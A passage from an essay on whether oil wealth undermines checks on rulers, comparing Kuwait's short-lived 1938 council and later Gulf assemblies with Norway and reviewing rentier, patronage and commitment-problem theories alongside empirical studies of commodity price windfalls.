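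Ahmad negotiated shrewdly over Kuwait's oil, playing British and American companies off against each other for more than ten years before he signed a contract whose proceeds he personally owned. Norway's government was just as shrewd with Phillips in 1962, but any money it gained would belong to a treasury that parliament controlled.

### Kuwait's council of 1938

The company struck oil at Burgan in February 1938. That month, by Cecil's account, one of the sheikh's officials had a taxi driver, Muhammad al-Barrak, publicly flogged for writing slogans against the ruler on walls. Al-Barrak had led a strike of taxi drivers against a ban on women leaving town alone, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Kuwait's Majlis Movement* (*majlis* is Arabic for council). The flogging brought together merchants, young nationalists with friends in Iraq, and members of the ruling family who resented their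 small allowances.

The merchants complained about the courts, the schools and the unequal distribution of state revenue. The concession promised much more money, and they organised to stop the ruling family from monopolising it, according to Country Studies. They were trying to establish a check on the ruler before the windfall.

Britain accidentally helped the merchants when a letter from Trenchard Fowle, its senior official in the Gulf, leaked. Fowle had written to Ahmad on 18 June suggesting an advisory council, which he hoped would let people air their grievances and keep them from turning to Iraq. The merchants took the letter as British support. At the end of June about 150 heads of leading families met and elected fourteen men, though the council's secretary later put the number of voters at 320. Ahmad offered money and privileges to anyone who would desert them, then pleaded illness,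 and finally consented in writing on 6 July.

What he got was far from advisory. The council's constitution had five articles:

1. The nation, through its elected representatives, was the source of all authority.
2. The council would make the laws on the budget, justice, public security, education, health and several other matters.
3. No treaty or concession, foreign or domestic, would be valid without its approval.
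4. It would act as the court of appeal until the country had one.
5. Its president would hold executive power.

This made the council the legislature, the highest court and the government all at once. The arrangement would have limited the sheikh's power, but it did not establish who would limit the council's. The council's president was Abdullah al-Salim, the sheikh's cousin.

The third article covered oil. Alebrahim, who worked from a copy of the council's minutes, shows that the members acted on it. They told Ahmad to inform every foreign concession holder that the council now reviewed concession agreements. On 23 July they wrote to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, one of the two owners of the Kuwait Oil Company, and had to send a reminder some weeks later. They also wrote several times to the Kuwait Oil Company and demanded the sheikh's official papers.

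The constitution put the budget under the council, but Fowle decided that Britain would continue to deal only with the sheikh, Ahmad, so the oil and air payments still went to him. According to the Qatar Digital Library, Britain began to back the sheikh again once the council members took an interest in oil, because it feared for its concession.

Kuwait's council had made itself more dependent on oil income by cutting duties on trade and abolishing the pearl tax, which had supplied a third of the government's annual revenue. Merchants benefited most from both measures. If the council had survived, it would probably have depended on oil money too, and Kuwait might have become a rentier state with a parliament of merchants.

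### How the council fell

During its half year in power, the council opened three schools, one of them for girls, set up a police force and ended several monopolies, including those on offal and a local soft drink. It also quickly made enemies of conservatives and the merchants who had held the monopolies. It banned dancing and drumming inside the town walls, and it threatened to punish one village for hiding bad tomatoes in the baskets it sent to market. When that village's fighting men were needed, they sided with the sheikh.

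The council's worst mistake was probably its treatment of the Shia, many of them of Iranian origin. All fourteen members were Sunni Arabs. They suspended Iranian immigration and forced out the sheikh's Shia secretary, who had been the community's link to the ruler. When thousands of people applied for British nationality in alarm, the council threatened to deport them. Fowle suggested giving the Shia one seat, which could not have changed the outcome of any vote, but the council refused.

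The council had also stopped the annual payments to the Bedouin tribes, but Ahmad kept paying them out of his own pocket. When he announced in December that he was dissolving the council, its members and followers barricaded themselves in the fort that held the state's weapons. Bedouin and villagers gathered at the sheikh's palace, ready to storm the fort. Both sides accepted arbitration. Ahmad insisted on holding it inside the fort, and his men occupied the fort as soon as the council agreed.

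Kuwait then held another election, with 400 voters and twenty seats, and most of the old members won seats again. In February 1939 Ahmad sent them a constitution of his own. It repealed every law of the first council, limited the new council to giving advice and let the sheikh dissolve it at will. One article barred the council from any matter involving the ruling family's assets. The members rejected the constitution, and in March Ahmad closed the council for good. His police shot one supporter dead, a court had another executed, and several members spent years in prison.

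Historians disagree about Britain's part in the dissolution. Cecil describes officials who mostly stood back, urged arbitration and were pleased with the result. Alebrahim writes that the British agent in Kuwait, Gerald de Gaury, approved the dissolution and offered the sheikh force if there was unrest. Either way, Britain preferred a single ruler who depended on British support over an elected body with friends in Baghdad. Fowle wrote that the balance had shifted towards the sheikh, "which suits us".

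Kuwait's council is the best available evidence that a Gulf monarchy was moving towards lasting checks on its ruler when the oil arrived, but it is far from conclusive. Its narrow electorate does not rule out a democratic future, since Norway's constitution of 1814 also excluded most people. However, the council lasted only months and alienated much of the country in that time. The sheikh's private income clearly helped him, because it paid the men who surrounded the council. Nobody can say how much of that income came from the oil company, or whether he would have won without the British. Pearling would have collapsed even without oil, though the ruler would then have been as short of money as the merchants.

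### Dubai and Bahrain

Dubai's movement also began with a dispute over taxis. In May 1938 the ruler's son attacked a car belonging to his cousin Mana, who had broken the son's taxi monopoly. Mana's branch of the family and the leading merchants used the quarrel to press their grievances against the ruler, Sheikh Said, who had grown rich on British payments while they lost money on pearls. They also resented British efforts, which Said accepted, to suppress the slave trade and arms smuggling, two of their remaining sources of income. By October they held half the town.

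Hugh Weightman, a British official, brokered a settlement aboard a naval sloop. It created a council of fifteen, chosen by the principal people of Dubai, with Said as its president. The council controlled all the state's income and spending, and Said received one-eighth of the revenue and had to carry out the majority's decisions. On paper, this limited the ruler's control of money more tightly than any Gulf monarchy does today. But Britain insisted on dealing only with the ruler, so the air and oil payments still went through him.

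The council opened schools, but it also gave jobs to its members' relatives, and Weightman reported that people felt they had exchanged one despot for a board of despots. When Said's son was getting married in March 1939, the council let the ruler's armed tribesmen into its part of town to fire their guns in celebration, because custom forbade violence at a wedding. On 29 March the tribesmen seized the area. Said's men killed one of the movement's leaders and bombarded Mana's house.

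Dubai found no oil until 1966, so an oil boom cannot explain why its council fell. Foreign payments had made Said less dependent on his merchants, but they came from companies that landed flying boats there or were still looking for oil.

In Bahrain, which had been exporting oil since 1934, the opposition won the least. In autumn 1938, young educated Bahrainis asked for an elected council, and oil workers asked for better conditions. The demands recorded in Qatar Digital Library's *File 19/169 III (C 80) Bahrain Reforms* include an assembly like Kuwait's and the removal of the British adviser. The police arrested the leaders and broke up a demonstration, and a strike at the oil company failed. The ruler refused a council but promised to reform the courts, and the company raised wages, according to the British report for 1938 in the Qatar Digital Library.

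Bahrain's ruler, the only one of the three who already had substantial oil revenue, conceded no council. That fits the argument that the order of institutions and oil money matters, but he also had a British adviser and an effective police force, and three small towns in a single year are limited evidence.

### What the merchants got instead

Kuwait exported its first oil in 1946, and its oil revenue rose from under $1 million that year to around $170 million in 1953. With that income, the ruler no longer needed the taxes of the merchants, who had once funded the state and now wanted money from it.

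Crystal (1990) calls the result "a trade of power for wealth" in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a study of Kuwait and Qatar. The merchants gave up their formal role in politics, and in return the rulers guaranteed their economic survival. In Kuwait, the state bought the merchants' land in the old town at generous prices and gave them building contracts. A 1960 law required Kuwaitis to own at least 51% of any company, so foreign firms needed a Kuwaiti partner to do business there. The ruling family also left most trade to the merchants. In Qatar, where the merchants had been fewer and weaker, the ruling family went into business itself.

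*State formation and oil* (Crystal, 1990) describes this deal as tacit, and it did not bind the merchants permanently. When Kuwait's emir closed parliament in 1986, merchants were among those who campaigned to bring it back. They had lost the power to make a ruler negotiate by withholding money, but they could still petition him like anyone else.

### Relatives in the ministries

The ruler's relatives gained the most. According to *Kuwait after oil* (Crystal, 1990), Kuwait's rulers relied on their families as little as they could before oil. A British survey from early in the twentieth century found that most of Mubarak's department heads were slaves and that even his sons had no executive power. From the 1950s, as the state grew, Kuwait's rulers appointed relatives to senior posts because they wanted loyal people in them. They also paid the family regular allowances.

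Herb calls this system "dynastic monarchy" in an earlier book, *All in the Family* (1999). In most Gulf monarchies, members of the ruling family hold the posts that matter most for staying in power, usually the interior, defence and foreign ministries. Dozens or hundreds of relatives would lose jobs and incomes if the monarchy fell, so they have a reason to settle their disputes in private. They can also remove a ruler. The Al Saud deposed King Saud in 1964, and relatives deposed Qatar's rulers in 1972 and 1995. The family can therefore check the ruler to some extent, but this protects its own interests, and citizens have no part in it.

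Saudi Arabia went furthest in dividing the state among princes, because it had so little government before the oil money came. Its council of ministers dates only from 1953. *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats* (Hertog, 2010) describes how senior princes received ministries as personal domains and built them up with oil money. Each could hire, spend and award contracts with little regard for the others. The military organisations built their own hospitals, schools and housing estates. The king distributed the budget and settled disputes, so the ministries competed for his favour and could hardly combine against him.

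The same money paid for well-run bodies, such as the central bank and the petrochemical company SABIC, whose managers had royal protection from other princes. In an article that Herb quotes, Hertog concludes that political circumstances determine which institutions a state builds with its oil money. Norway's parliament could reduce Statoil's power in 1984 because parliament was older than the company and did not owe its existence to oil. Saudi Arabia had no comparable body that could reduce the power of a prince's ministry.

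### Kuwait's parliament after the money

Abdullah al-Salim, who had presided over the council of 1938, became Kuwait's ruler in 1950. He spread the new revenue widely through schools, hospitals and jobs, and in November 1962 he approved a constitution with an elected parliament. His experience with the council probably influenced him, as did Iraq's claim to Kuwait within days of Kuwait's independence in 1961, which gave him good reason to keep the public's support.

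Kuwait's constitution made natural resources the property of the state and allowed oil concessions only by law. The National Assembly, made up of fifty elected members and the ministers, had to approve the budget, and an audit bureau reported to it. Elected members could question ministers and vote them out one at a time, and a two-thirds majority could override the emir's veto. The assembly could not choose the prime minister, who always came from the ruling family. The emir could dissolve the assembly but then had to call elections within two months.

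Kuwait's assembly used its powers to influence oil policy. In 1973 its members opposed an agreement that would have given Kuwait 25% of the Kuwait Oil Company, and the government renegotiated and got 60%. For years they held up a plan to bring foreign companies into the northern fields. In December 2008, under pressure from members, the cabinet cancelled a $17 billion petrochemical venture with the American company Dow days before it was due to start, and Kuwait later paid Dow about $2.2 billion in damages and costs. A parliament with the power to block government plans will sometimes make the wrong decision, as Norway's Storting arguably did with the petrol tax in 1986.

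The Kuwaiti parliament's most striking decision, which was unrelated to oil, was its vote in January 2006 to remove an emir who was too ill to take the oath. The ruling family had already agreed on a successor, so the members were settling a family dispute more than overthrowing a ruler. Still, no other Gulf parliament has done anything like it.

Since Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, he and his cabinet have decided everything about oil revenue by decree. Successive assemblies had refused to pass a law letting the state borrow again, partly because members suspected waste. In March 2025 the government issued one by decree, with a debt ceiling of 30 billion dinars, or nearly $100 billion.

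### Bahrain, the UAE and Qatar

After Bahrain became independent in 1971, its emir approved a constitution, and in December 1973 male citizens elected thirty members of an assembly, who sat with fourteen ministers. Leftists and religious conservatives in the assembly disagreed about most things but united against a decree that let the government detain people for up to three years without trial. The emir dissolved the assembly in August 1975 and did not hold the elections the constitution required, leaving Bahrain without an elected parliament for the next 27 years.

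The UAE's Federal National Council has never had much power since it first met in 1972. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its forty members and, since 2006, have selected the voters who elect the other half. The council discusses the federal budget and can recommend changes. But the constitution leaves each emirate in charge of its own oil, and nearly all of the country's oil is in Abu Dhabi. The council therefore has no control over Abu Dhabi's oil income, the largest in the country, however its members are chosen.

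Qatar has returned to a fully appointed Shura Council after a single election. Its constitution, which voters approved in 2003, provided for citizens to elect 30 of the council's 45 members. The first election came only in October 2021, under a law that kept many citizens from voting because their families had not been in Qatar before 1930. Members of the large Al Murra tribe protested. In 2024 the emir argued that elections threatened national unity and proposed appointing all the members again. Qatar has no organised opposition, and about 90% of voters approved the change on 5 November, according to the official count.

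The table sets out what each assembly can do about oil revenue at the end of 2026.

| Country | Who chooses the members | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | No assembly is sitting | Nothing | Everything is up to the emir and cabinet |
| Bahrain | Citizens elect 40; the king appoints 40 | Votes on the state budget, including its oil income | The elected members cannot outvote the appointed ones without defections |
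| UAE | Rulers appoint half; selected voters choose half | Comments on the federal budget | Anything about Abu Dhabi's oil income |
| Qatar | The emir | Approves the budget on paper | Has no independence from the emir, who picks every member |
| Saudi Arabia | The king | Reviews ministries' reports and gives advice | The budget, which the king issues by decree |
| Oman | Citizens elect one chamber; the sultan appoints the other | Makes recommendations on the draft budget | The final budget, which the sultan issues |

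No elected majority in the six Gulf states can now deny a ruler oil money. Bahrain's elected chamber comes closest to limiting its ruler's power, but the king can dissolve it, and the government has banned the main opposition parties.

### What citizens get, and who counts as one

Citizens still receive a good deal, usually including free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and fuel, help with housing and no income tax. This is in addition to public jobs, which Herb notes supply most of citizens' income in Kuwait. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Oman have less money per citizen and have been trimming these benefits. All three have introduced value-added tax, and Oman has passed a law for an income tax on high earners from 2028. The theory of the order argument should explain why rulers who answer to nobody share even this much.

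Most residents of the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain are not citizens, and neither are about two in five residents of Saudi Arabia and Oman. These noncitizens build the cities and staff the shops and hospitals, usually on permits that depend on an employer, and they have almost no route to citizenship. Even an elected parliament with full control of the oil money would not represent them. Herb points out that Norway and Trinidad are also rich in rents but have no such split between citizens and noncitizens, and that Norway's public sector employs a smaller share of workers than Denmark's.

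Kuwait was reluctant to admit new citizens before it had oil money. The council of 1938 turned away Iranian immigrants and barred naturalised foreigners from owning land or practising a trade without its permission, eight years before the country sold any oil.

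## Why would the order of institutions and wealth matter?

Kuwait's merchants could bargain with their sheikh while he depended on their taxes, and they lost that power once an oil company was paying him. One group of theories generalises from cases like this. Other theories concern how a windfall affects the value of holding office, the choices of ambitious people, or the credibility of a ruler's promises. Each gives a reason why oil might damage politics, but in some of them the order of events hardly matters.

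### Taxes and bargaining

The economist Hossein Mahdavy first defined the rentier state in 1970, as Morrison (2009) notes in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*. The political economist Giacomo Luciani later developed the political side of the idea. A government funded by its people's production has to tax them, and people who pay tax want a say in how the government spends it. A government with foreign income can avoid taxing its people and negotiating with them over spending.

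*A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) modelled the bargain formally. A ruler who needs revenue has to give the people who supply it some influence over policy, and they get more influence if they can easily escape the tax. Kuwait's pearl merchants were in a strong position because their wealth was in ships, which they could take to Bahrain.

This theory is about where the state's money comes from now, so a parliament should weaken if taxes stop mattering, however long it has existed. *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005) describes an early version of the argument by the economic historians North and Thomas. English kings had to negotiate with lords and commoners to pay for their wars, while silver from the Americas freed the Spanish crown from its parliament, the Cortes. The Cortes weakened even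 though it was much older than the silver. On this view, Norway's parliament is safe as long as ordinary taxes supply most of the state's revenue, and it becomes less safe as the oil fund replaces them.

The history behind the theory is in dispute. Deborah Boucoyannis, a political scientist, argues in Scholars Strategy Network's *History Teaches That Taxing the Wealthy Gives Them a Stake* that England became a constitutional state because its government could demand large contributions from its most privileged subjects. The usual explanation is that strong subjects limited what the government could collect. If Boucoyannis is right, Kuwait's merchants, who could sail away to avoid a tax, were a poor foundation for a lasting parliament, with or without oil.

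Herb (2005), in *No Representation without Taxation?*, raised a different objection. Oil makes a country richer, and richer countries are more often democratic. Suppose, with invented figures, that oil has raised a country's income from $4,000 to $20,000 a head. The country looks undemocratic beside others at $20,000, but without oil it would have stayed at $4,000, where many countries are undemocratic too. Herb estimated what resource exporters' incomes would have been without their resources, and how democratic they would likely have been at those incomes. By this measure, resources did negligible net harm to democracy. The tax mechanism could still be at work if higher income cancels out its effect, but then it cannot explain much about the average oil exporter.

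Kubinec and Milner (2024), in *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, tested the mechanism on individuals. They surveyed 9,721 Algerians online between April and July 2019, during the Hirak, the mass protests that drove President Abdelaziz Bouteflika from office. Some participants entered what they spent on fuel and on goods subject to value-added tax, then saw how much more they would pay in Tunisia, a neighbouring country that had democratic institutions at the time but little oil. The comparison improved their opinion of the Algerian government's performance but, on average, did not make them less willing to protest. Wealthy participants became less willing to protest and poor ones more willing, apparently because the wealthy hoped the protests would bring better institutions while the poor wanted a fairer division of the money.

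The experiment changed what people knew, not their actual taxes, so it cannot show what decades without income tax do to a society. But it counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which cheap fuel and low taxes keep people politically quiet. Kubinec and Milner also cite research by Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues, who found that people's demands for accountability depend on whether they feel the revenue is theirs, and not only on whether it came from taxes. Early institutions may help create that feeling. Norway's parliament declared the seabed's resources public property six years before anyone found oil there, so Norwegians had some reason to think of the money as their own from the start.

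### Grabbing or producing

Before their study of Norway, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) proposed a general theory of entrepreneurs in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*. Entrepreneurs can be producers, who run businesses, or grabbers, who specialise in capturing resource rents, for instance through corruption. The model represents institutions by a single number, λ, the amount of rent a producer receives for every dollar a grabber receives. If λ is 0, grabbers take all the rent, and if it is 1, everyone gets the same share, so grabbing brings no extra rent.

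Everyone chooses to produce if λ is at least

λ* = R / (R + P)

where R is the country's total rents and P is the total profit its entrepreneurs would make if all of them produced. With rents of 50 and potential profits of 50, the threshold is 0.5. If a windfall raises the rents to 150, the threshold rises to 0.75. A country with λ of 0.6 had good enough institutions before the windfall and does not have them afterwards, although nothing about the institutions has changed.

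Below the threshold, more rents make the country poorer. Modern firms depend on one another's spending, so each producer who turns to grabbing rents lowers the profits of the remaining producers, and some of them switch too. In the model, the lost production exceeds the windfall.

Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on the growth of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resources by the share of primary exports, such as crops and minerals, in national income in 1970, and institutions by an index from 0 to 1 covering corruption, the rule of law and similar matters. The estimated effect of resources on growth was:

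−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

In a country halfway up the index, an export share 10 percentage points higher went with growth about 0.7 percentage points a year lower. The effect reaches zero at an index of 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries, including Norway, scored that high. When the African countries are left out, the estimated role of institutions is smaller and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

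This supports the order argument less than it may seem to. The ratings behind the index date from the 1980s, too late to show what institutions were like before the oil boom of the 1970s. Norway's export share dates from 1970, before it produced much oil. The outcome measured is also economic growth, not political control. A monarchy with honest courts and no elections could have a high λ, so the theory might explain why a country's wealth grows without explaining who controls it.

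In the theory, the state of institutions when the windfall arrives matters, and it matters more if the windfall then damages them. The same economists call this a double resource curse in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006). A country that starts below the threshold first loses production, and then its institutions weaken, pushing it further below the threshold.

### Jobs for votes

Robinson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to politicians. In their model, an incumbent faces an election, controls the country's oil and can hire voters into the public sector to win their support. The original model contained an error in the formula for the politician's interests. They acknowledged the error in a 2013 note, also called *Political foundations of the resource curse*, which presents a simpler model with the same conclusions.

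Suppose a public job pays a wage of 1 in each of two terms, and the incumbent has a 50% chance of re-election. One more job costs 1 now and another 1 if the incumbent wins, or 1.5 on average. If the job raises the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth creating if the incumbent expects to control more than 1,500 in rents after the election, net of wages. A lasting oil boom raises those rents, so the incumbent hires more people away from more productive work in private firms.

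The same boom has one good effect, which is to make politicians more patient about selling oil. A politician with a 50% chance of losing office counts next term's oil at half its value and so sells too much now. The extra jobs make re-election more likely, which gives the politician more reason to leave oil for later. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from how governments spend the money, not from how fast they pump.

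Institutions affect how many votes a government can win by handing out jobs. If it has to hire on merit, an extra post wins the incumbent no votes, and the boom simply makes the country richer. Norway's constitution had protected most senior officials from dismissal since 1814, which would have left the parties of the 1970s with fewer jobs to hand out. Herb, however, finds that the model does little to explain how labour markets affect politics in the Gulf, where rulers hire citizens without needing their votes.

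Elections also give selfish politicians a reason to share oil revenue. In *Petro Populism* (2014), Matsen, Natvik and Torvik point out that politicians have to stay in office to keep enjoying the money, so even those who care mostly about personal gain will provide voters with goods and services. The danger is that they spend too much on these, and Norway's subsidies and tax cuts of the mid-1970s look like a mild case.

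### The prize of office

Resource rents make power more valuable and give an incumbent money to keep it. In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) model both effects to show when an incumbent will accept a fair contest.

In each period of Caselli and Tesei's model, the incumbent (a president, a party leadership or a ruling family) receives the country's resource rents, spends some on staying in power and consumes the rest. A challenger then decides whether to try to take over. Spending on staying in power ranges from patronage and vote-buying, through intimidation and show trials, to banning elections. Caselli and Tesei define a democracy as a country where the incumbent spends nothing on any of these.

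| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Rents in each period |
| B | Spending on staying in power |
| β | How much the incumbent values the next period compared with this one (between 0 and 1) |
| Ω | The challenger's chance of winning a fair contest |
| δ | How effectively spending reduces that chance |
| Θ | What holding office is worth apart from the rents, such as status |

The challenger wins with probability Ωe^(−δB), where B is the incumbent's spending. This probability is Ω when B is zero and falls as B rises, but each additional unit of spending lowers it by less.

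To find out when an incumbent will play fair, start with what office is worth to someone who does. Each period brings Θ + A, and the incumbent survives to the next with probability 1 − Ω. Added up over the future, this gives

V = (Θ + A) / [1 − β(1 − Ω)]

The first unit spent on staying in power costs one unit of consumption. It lowers the challenger's chance by δΩ, and so brings a gain of βδΩV. The incumbent plays fair as long as that gain is no more than 1. Solving for A gives the largest rents at which democracy survives:

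A0 = [1 − β(1 − Ω) − βΩδΘ] / (βΩδ)

With β = 0.9, Ω = 0.5 and Θ = 1, the threshold is 0.325 / 0.225, or about 1.44, if δ is 0.5, and 0.46 / 0.09, or about 5.11, if δ is 0.2. Rents of 4 therefore end democracy in a country where δ is 0.5 but not in one where it is 0.2. The next table shows what the incumbent does at several levels of rent.

| Rents | δ = 0.5: spent on staying in power | δ = 0.5: challenger's chance | δ = 0.2: spent on staying in power | δ = 0.2: challenger's chance |
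|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.87 | 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 3.89 | 7% | 2.26 | 32% |
| 12 | 5.15 | 4% | 4.99 | 18% |

Small windfalls have no effect on a country well below its threshold. They have the largest effect on a country that has just crossed it, and a smaller effect on one that is already very autocratic, because the incumbent there has already bought most of the security that money can buy. Caselli and Tesei also found this pattern in commodity price data.

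Caselli and Tesei explain Norway's case by a low δ or a low Θ. Money may do little to keep a Norwegian politician in office if citizens do not defer to the powerful and will go to considerable trouble to challenge abuses. They also mention that leaders in some countries can use ethnic loyalties to get more out of their money. Office is also less worth clinging to if it brings more duties than privileges.

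In the model, rents are the government's only income, so taxpayers have no bargaining power. The model also has no separate parliament or court, so such bodies can affect the result only by changing a number like δ. Caselli and Tesei consider their most restrictive assumption to be that the incumbent's other spending has no effect on the contest, which means that voters don't punish theft or reward good hospitals.

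They relax that assumption in a footnote, where the incumbent can also win support by spending on public services. If a unit spent on services reduces the challenger's chance by more than a unit spent on repression does, the incumbent spends only on services. The country then remains a democracy whatever happens to its rents. This may describe Norway better than a low δ, which protects a country only up to a certain level of rents. In the table, rents of 8 end democracy in both countries.

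### Where timing could come in

The formula for A0 has no term for a country's past. Two countries with the same rents and the same β, Ω, δ and Θ end up with the same kind of government, even if one had a parliament for a century before its oil and the other had none. Caselli and Tesei's model therefore explains Norway by the low returns to holding on to power, not by timing.

Timing could still matter if earlier institutions change those returns. Judges whom the government cannot dismiss make show trials harder to arrange, and a free press makes it harder to hide bought votes. Regular elections may also make spending on hospitals a better way to stay in office than spending on police. If a century and a half of parliamentary government changed the returns in this way in Norway, the order of events mattered. But Norway's δ could have been low for other reasons, such as a large class of independent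 farmers or the example of its neighbours. In that case, an oil discovery in 1800 might have done little harm.

Timing would also matter if more than one outcome could sustain itself in the same country. Caselli and Tesei raise this possibility in another footnote but do not work it out. In their main model, an incumbent who loses power gets nothing more, whoever takes over. Suppose instead that former leaders live on as private citizens and fare worse under a repressive government. An incumbent who expects a repressive successor then has a strong reason to repress opponents to stay in power, while one who expects a decent successor has less to fear from losing. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling for generations, and a country's history determines which one it has when the oil arrives.

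When Kåre Willoch's government fell over the petrol tax in 1986, he lost only his job as Norway's prime minister. Some members of Kuwait's council spent years in prison after 1939 and learned to expect worse from a political defeat. The two countries may well have been in different self-sustaining patterns, but different values of δ could also explain these events. Telling the explanations apart would require a country that switched patterns after a shock and did not switch back once the shock had passed.

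### Promises that nobody can enforce

Someone who controls a windfall can promise to share it and then change their mind. Economists call this a commitment problem. It is central to Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of democracy, best known from *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their account, European elites gave ordinary people the vote in the nineteenth century because protesters would not have been satisfied with a promise of higher spending that elites could break once the protests ended.

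In a hypothetical example, a ruler receives 100 a year in rents, and citizens could secure 30 a year by a successful revolt. They are organised enough to revolt only one year in ten. In such a year the ruler would pay them up to the entire 100, but that averages only 10 a year because the payments stop when the danger passes. Citizens can't rely on a promise to keep paying in the quiet years, so the ruler has to crush the revolt or give up some power. If citizens could revolt every second year, payments of 60 in those years would average 30, and the ruler could keep all the power. Sharing wealth can therefore substitute for sharing power only when citizens are able to revolt often enough.

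This mechanism gives the order of events the clearest role of the four. If citizens can already remove the government when the windfall arrives, they do not need its promises. Norway's spending rule is not binding either, but voters can punish the parties that break it. If the windfall comes first, a ruler who already has the money must create an institution that can take it away. The ruler will do so only under a threat that is too strong to crush and too expensive to buy off, and oil makes both easier.

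A constitution constrains a ruler only if citizens can defend it. Kuwait's emir could suspend the elected assembly in 2024 because the ruling family still controlled the army, the police and a large income that did not depend on taxpayers.

Robinson and colleagues argue that voters have more reason to trust a public job than a promise of money, because the government gives the job before the election and would find it hard to take back. This may be part of why so much Gulf oil money reaches citizens as salaries. A job is still a much weaker guarantee than a vote, since the government can let salaries fall behind prices or stop hiring the next generation.

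Oil may even make power easier to share in some countries. Where a few people own most of the wealth, they fear that a democratic majority would tax it away, and oil revenue gives that majority something else to spend. Caselli and Tesei credit this argument to the political scientist Thad Dunning. Herb lists several other ways oil might help democracy, including better education and a larger middle class, and at least nine ways it might do harm. The commitment problem suggests that checks will seldom develop after a windfall, but it cannot rule them out.

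### Why share the money at all?

The theories so far explain why an unchecked ruler would keep the money. Oman's Sultan Said bin Taimur largely did so after oil was found in the 1960s. His 1968 budget gave 75% of spending to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He feared that schools would produce rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

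Said still faced rebels, and Eibl and Hertog trace the growing threat through British diplomatic files. An uprising began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. In 1968 its leaders adopted Marxism and set out to liberate the whole country and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. Their main complaint was that Omanis remained poor while the oil money came in and people in nearby states lived better every year. A second movement appeared in the north in 1969 and attacked the armed forces there in 1970. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

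Qaboos and the British agreed that only development would prevent a revolution. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, from 20.6 million to 46 million rials. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Diplomats soon reported that Dhofaris were returning to the sultan's side.

The change of policy followed the threat and not the oil, which had been bringing in money for several years under Said. But oil can help create such a threat. In Cabrales and Hauk's model, in *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, a government has to avoid policies that would provoke a revolution, and resource discoveries may lead to revolution where political institutions are weak, so oil can create the threat that forces a ruler to share the revenue.

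According to Eibl and Hertog, only some threats have this effect. Mass movements that want to take over the central government can have it, because their supporters might settle for a better life under the existing ruler. Separatists want to leave the country, so a new hospital does little to win them over, and a ruler can deal with a jealous relative by paying him directly. In the worldwide data, the effect appears for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, although there were few of those to study.

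Oman is an unusual case to build a theory on, because British advisers held key posts and the ruler's son wanted his father's throne. Every oil state in Arabia faced revolutionary movements at some point, so the region has no unthreatened ruler for comparison. Eibl and Hertog also could not test whether oil-rich rulers who feel safe treat their people worse than rulers without oil do.

Oman's later history is also hard to reconcile with the commitment problem. The left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government continued to provide generous services for decades. Eibl and Hertog believe that fear of reviving the opposition prevents cuts. If they are right, the threat of revolt never entirely goes away once people are used to free schools and hospitals, and it protects their benefits better than the simple theory predicts.

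A ruler who feels threatened could offer a parliament as well as hospitals, but Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to prefer welfare, because they can afford it without giving up much of their own income or any control over policy. They can also afford repression at the same time. Repression increased after such threats in both rich and poor countries. In 1975, Qaboos had a budget many times larger than his father's and still spent 45% of it on defence and security.

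## Do windfalls leave existing democracies intact?

Resource windfalls mostly leave existing democracies intact, if "intact" means that elections and parliaments continue. Economists who separate countries by how democratic they were before a windfall tend to find that it barely changes democracies, but slows democratization or entrenches authoritarian rule elsewhere. However, there is evidence that corruption can rise in a working democracy when the government receives money it did not have to raise in taxes.

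These studies are relevant to the weak form of the order argument, which claims that established democracies survive windfalls. They differ a good deal in what they count as a windfall. The order argument is mainly about the discovery of oil, which is a different event from a jump in the price of oil that a country already sells.

### When export prices rise

Caselli and Tesei needed windfalls that governments had not caused. For each of 131 countries, they identified the commodity that led its exports in the most years between 1962 and 2009. It was coffee in 11 countries and oil in 30, including Norway, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, the UAE and Oman. Bahrain's was aluminium. They counted a rise in the world price of that commodity as a windfall. Few countries sell enough to move the world price, so a country's own politics is unlikely to have caused the rise.

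The study compared how much the price grew over three years with how much each country's Polity score changed over the following year. It controlled for each country's long-run trend and for events that affected all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War. Countries that scored zero or more count as democracies, including many that the Polity Project calls mixed.

In autocracies, democracy scores fell after prices rose, and they fell most where some political competition remained. A 10% price rise lowered the long-run score by about 1.65 points in a weak autocracy scoring −2, such as Ecuador in its autocratic years, and by 0.8 points in a firmer one scoring −6, such as Nigeria. It had almost no effect in autocracies at the bottom of the scale.

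Kazakhstan's score, for example, fell from −4 to −6. The price of oil had doubled in the three years before 2002, when President Nursultan Nazarbayev brought in strict rules for registering political parties. The number of legal parties dropped from 19 to 8 within a year, and two opposition leaders went to prison.

For the weak autocracy, the published coefficients imply a fall of only about a tenth of a point within a year. The long-run figures are larger because scores drift back very slowly and the effect builds up over many years, so they fit a long boom better than a single jump.

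The estimated effect on democracies is close to zero. If the oil price grows 10 percentage points a year faster, the next year's score changes by about −0.042 points in the average autocracy and +0.013 in the average democracy. The margin of error for democracies runs from roughly −0.02 to +0.05, which rules out harm as large as autocracies suffered and so is stronger evidence than merely failing to find an effect. The pattern also holds without the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, whose decisions can move the price. However, the sample of 30 oil exporters is too small to show that weak autocracies react more than entrenched ones.

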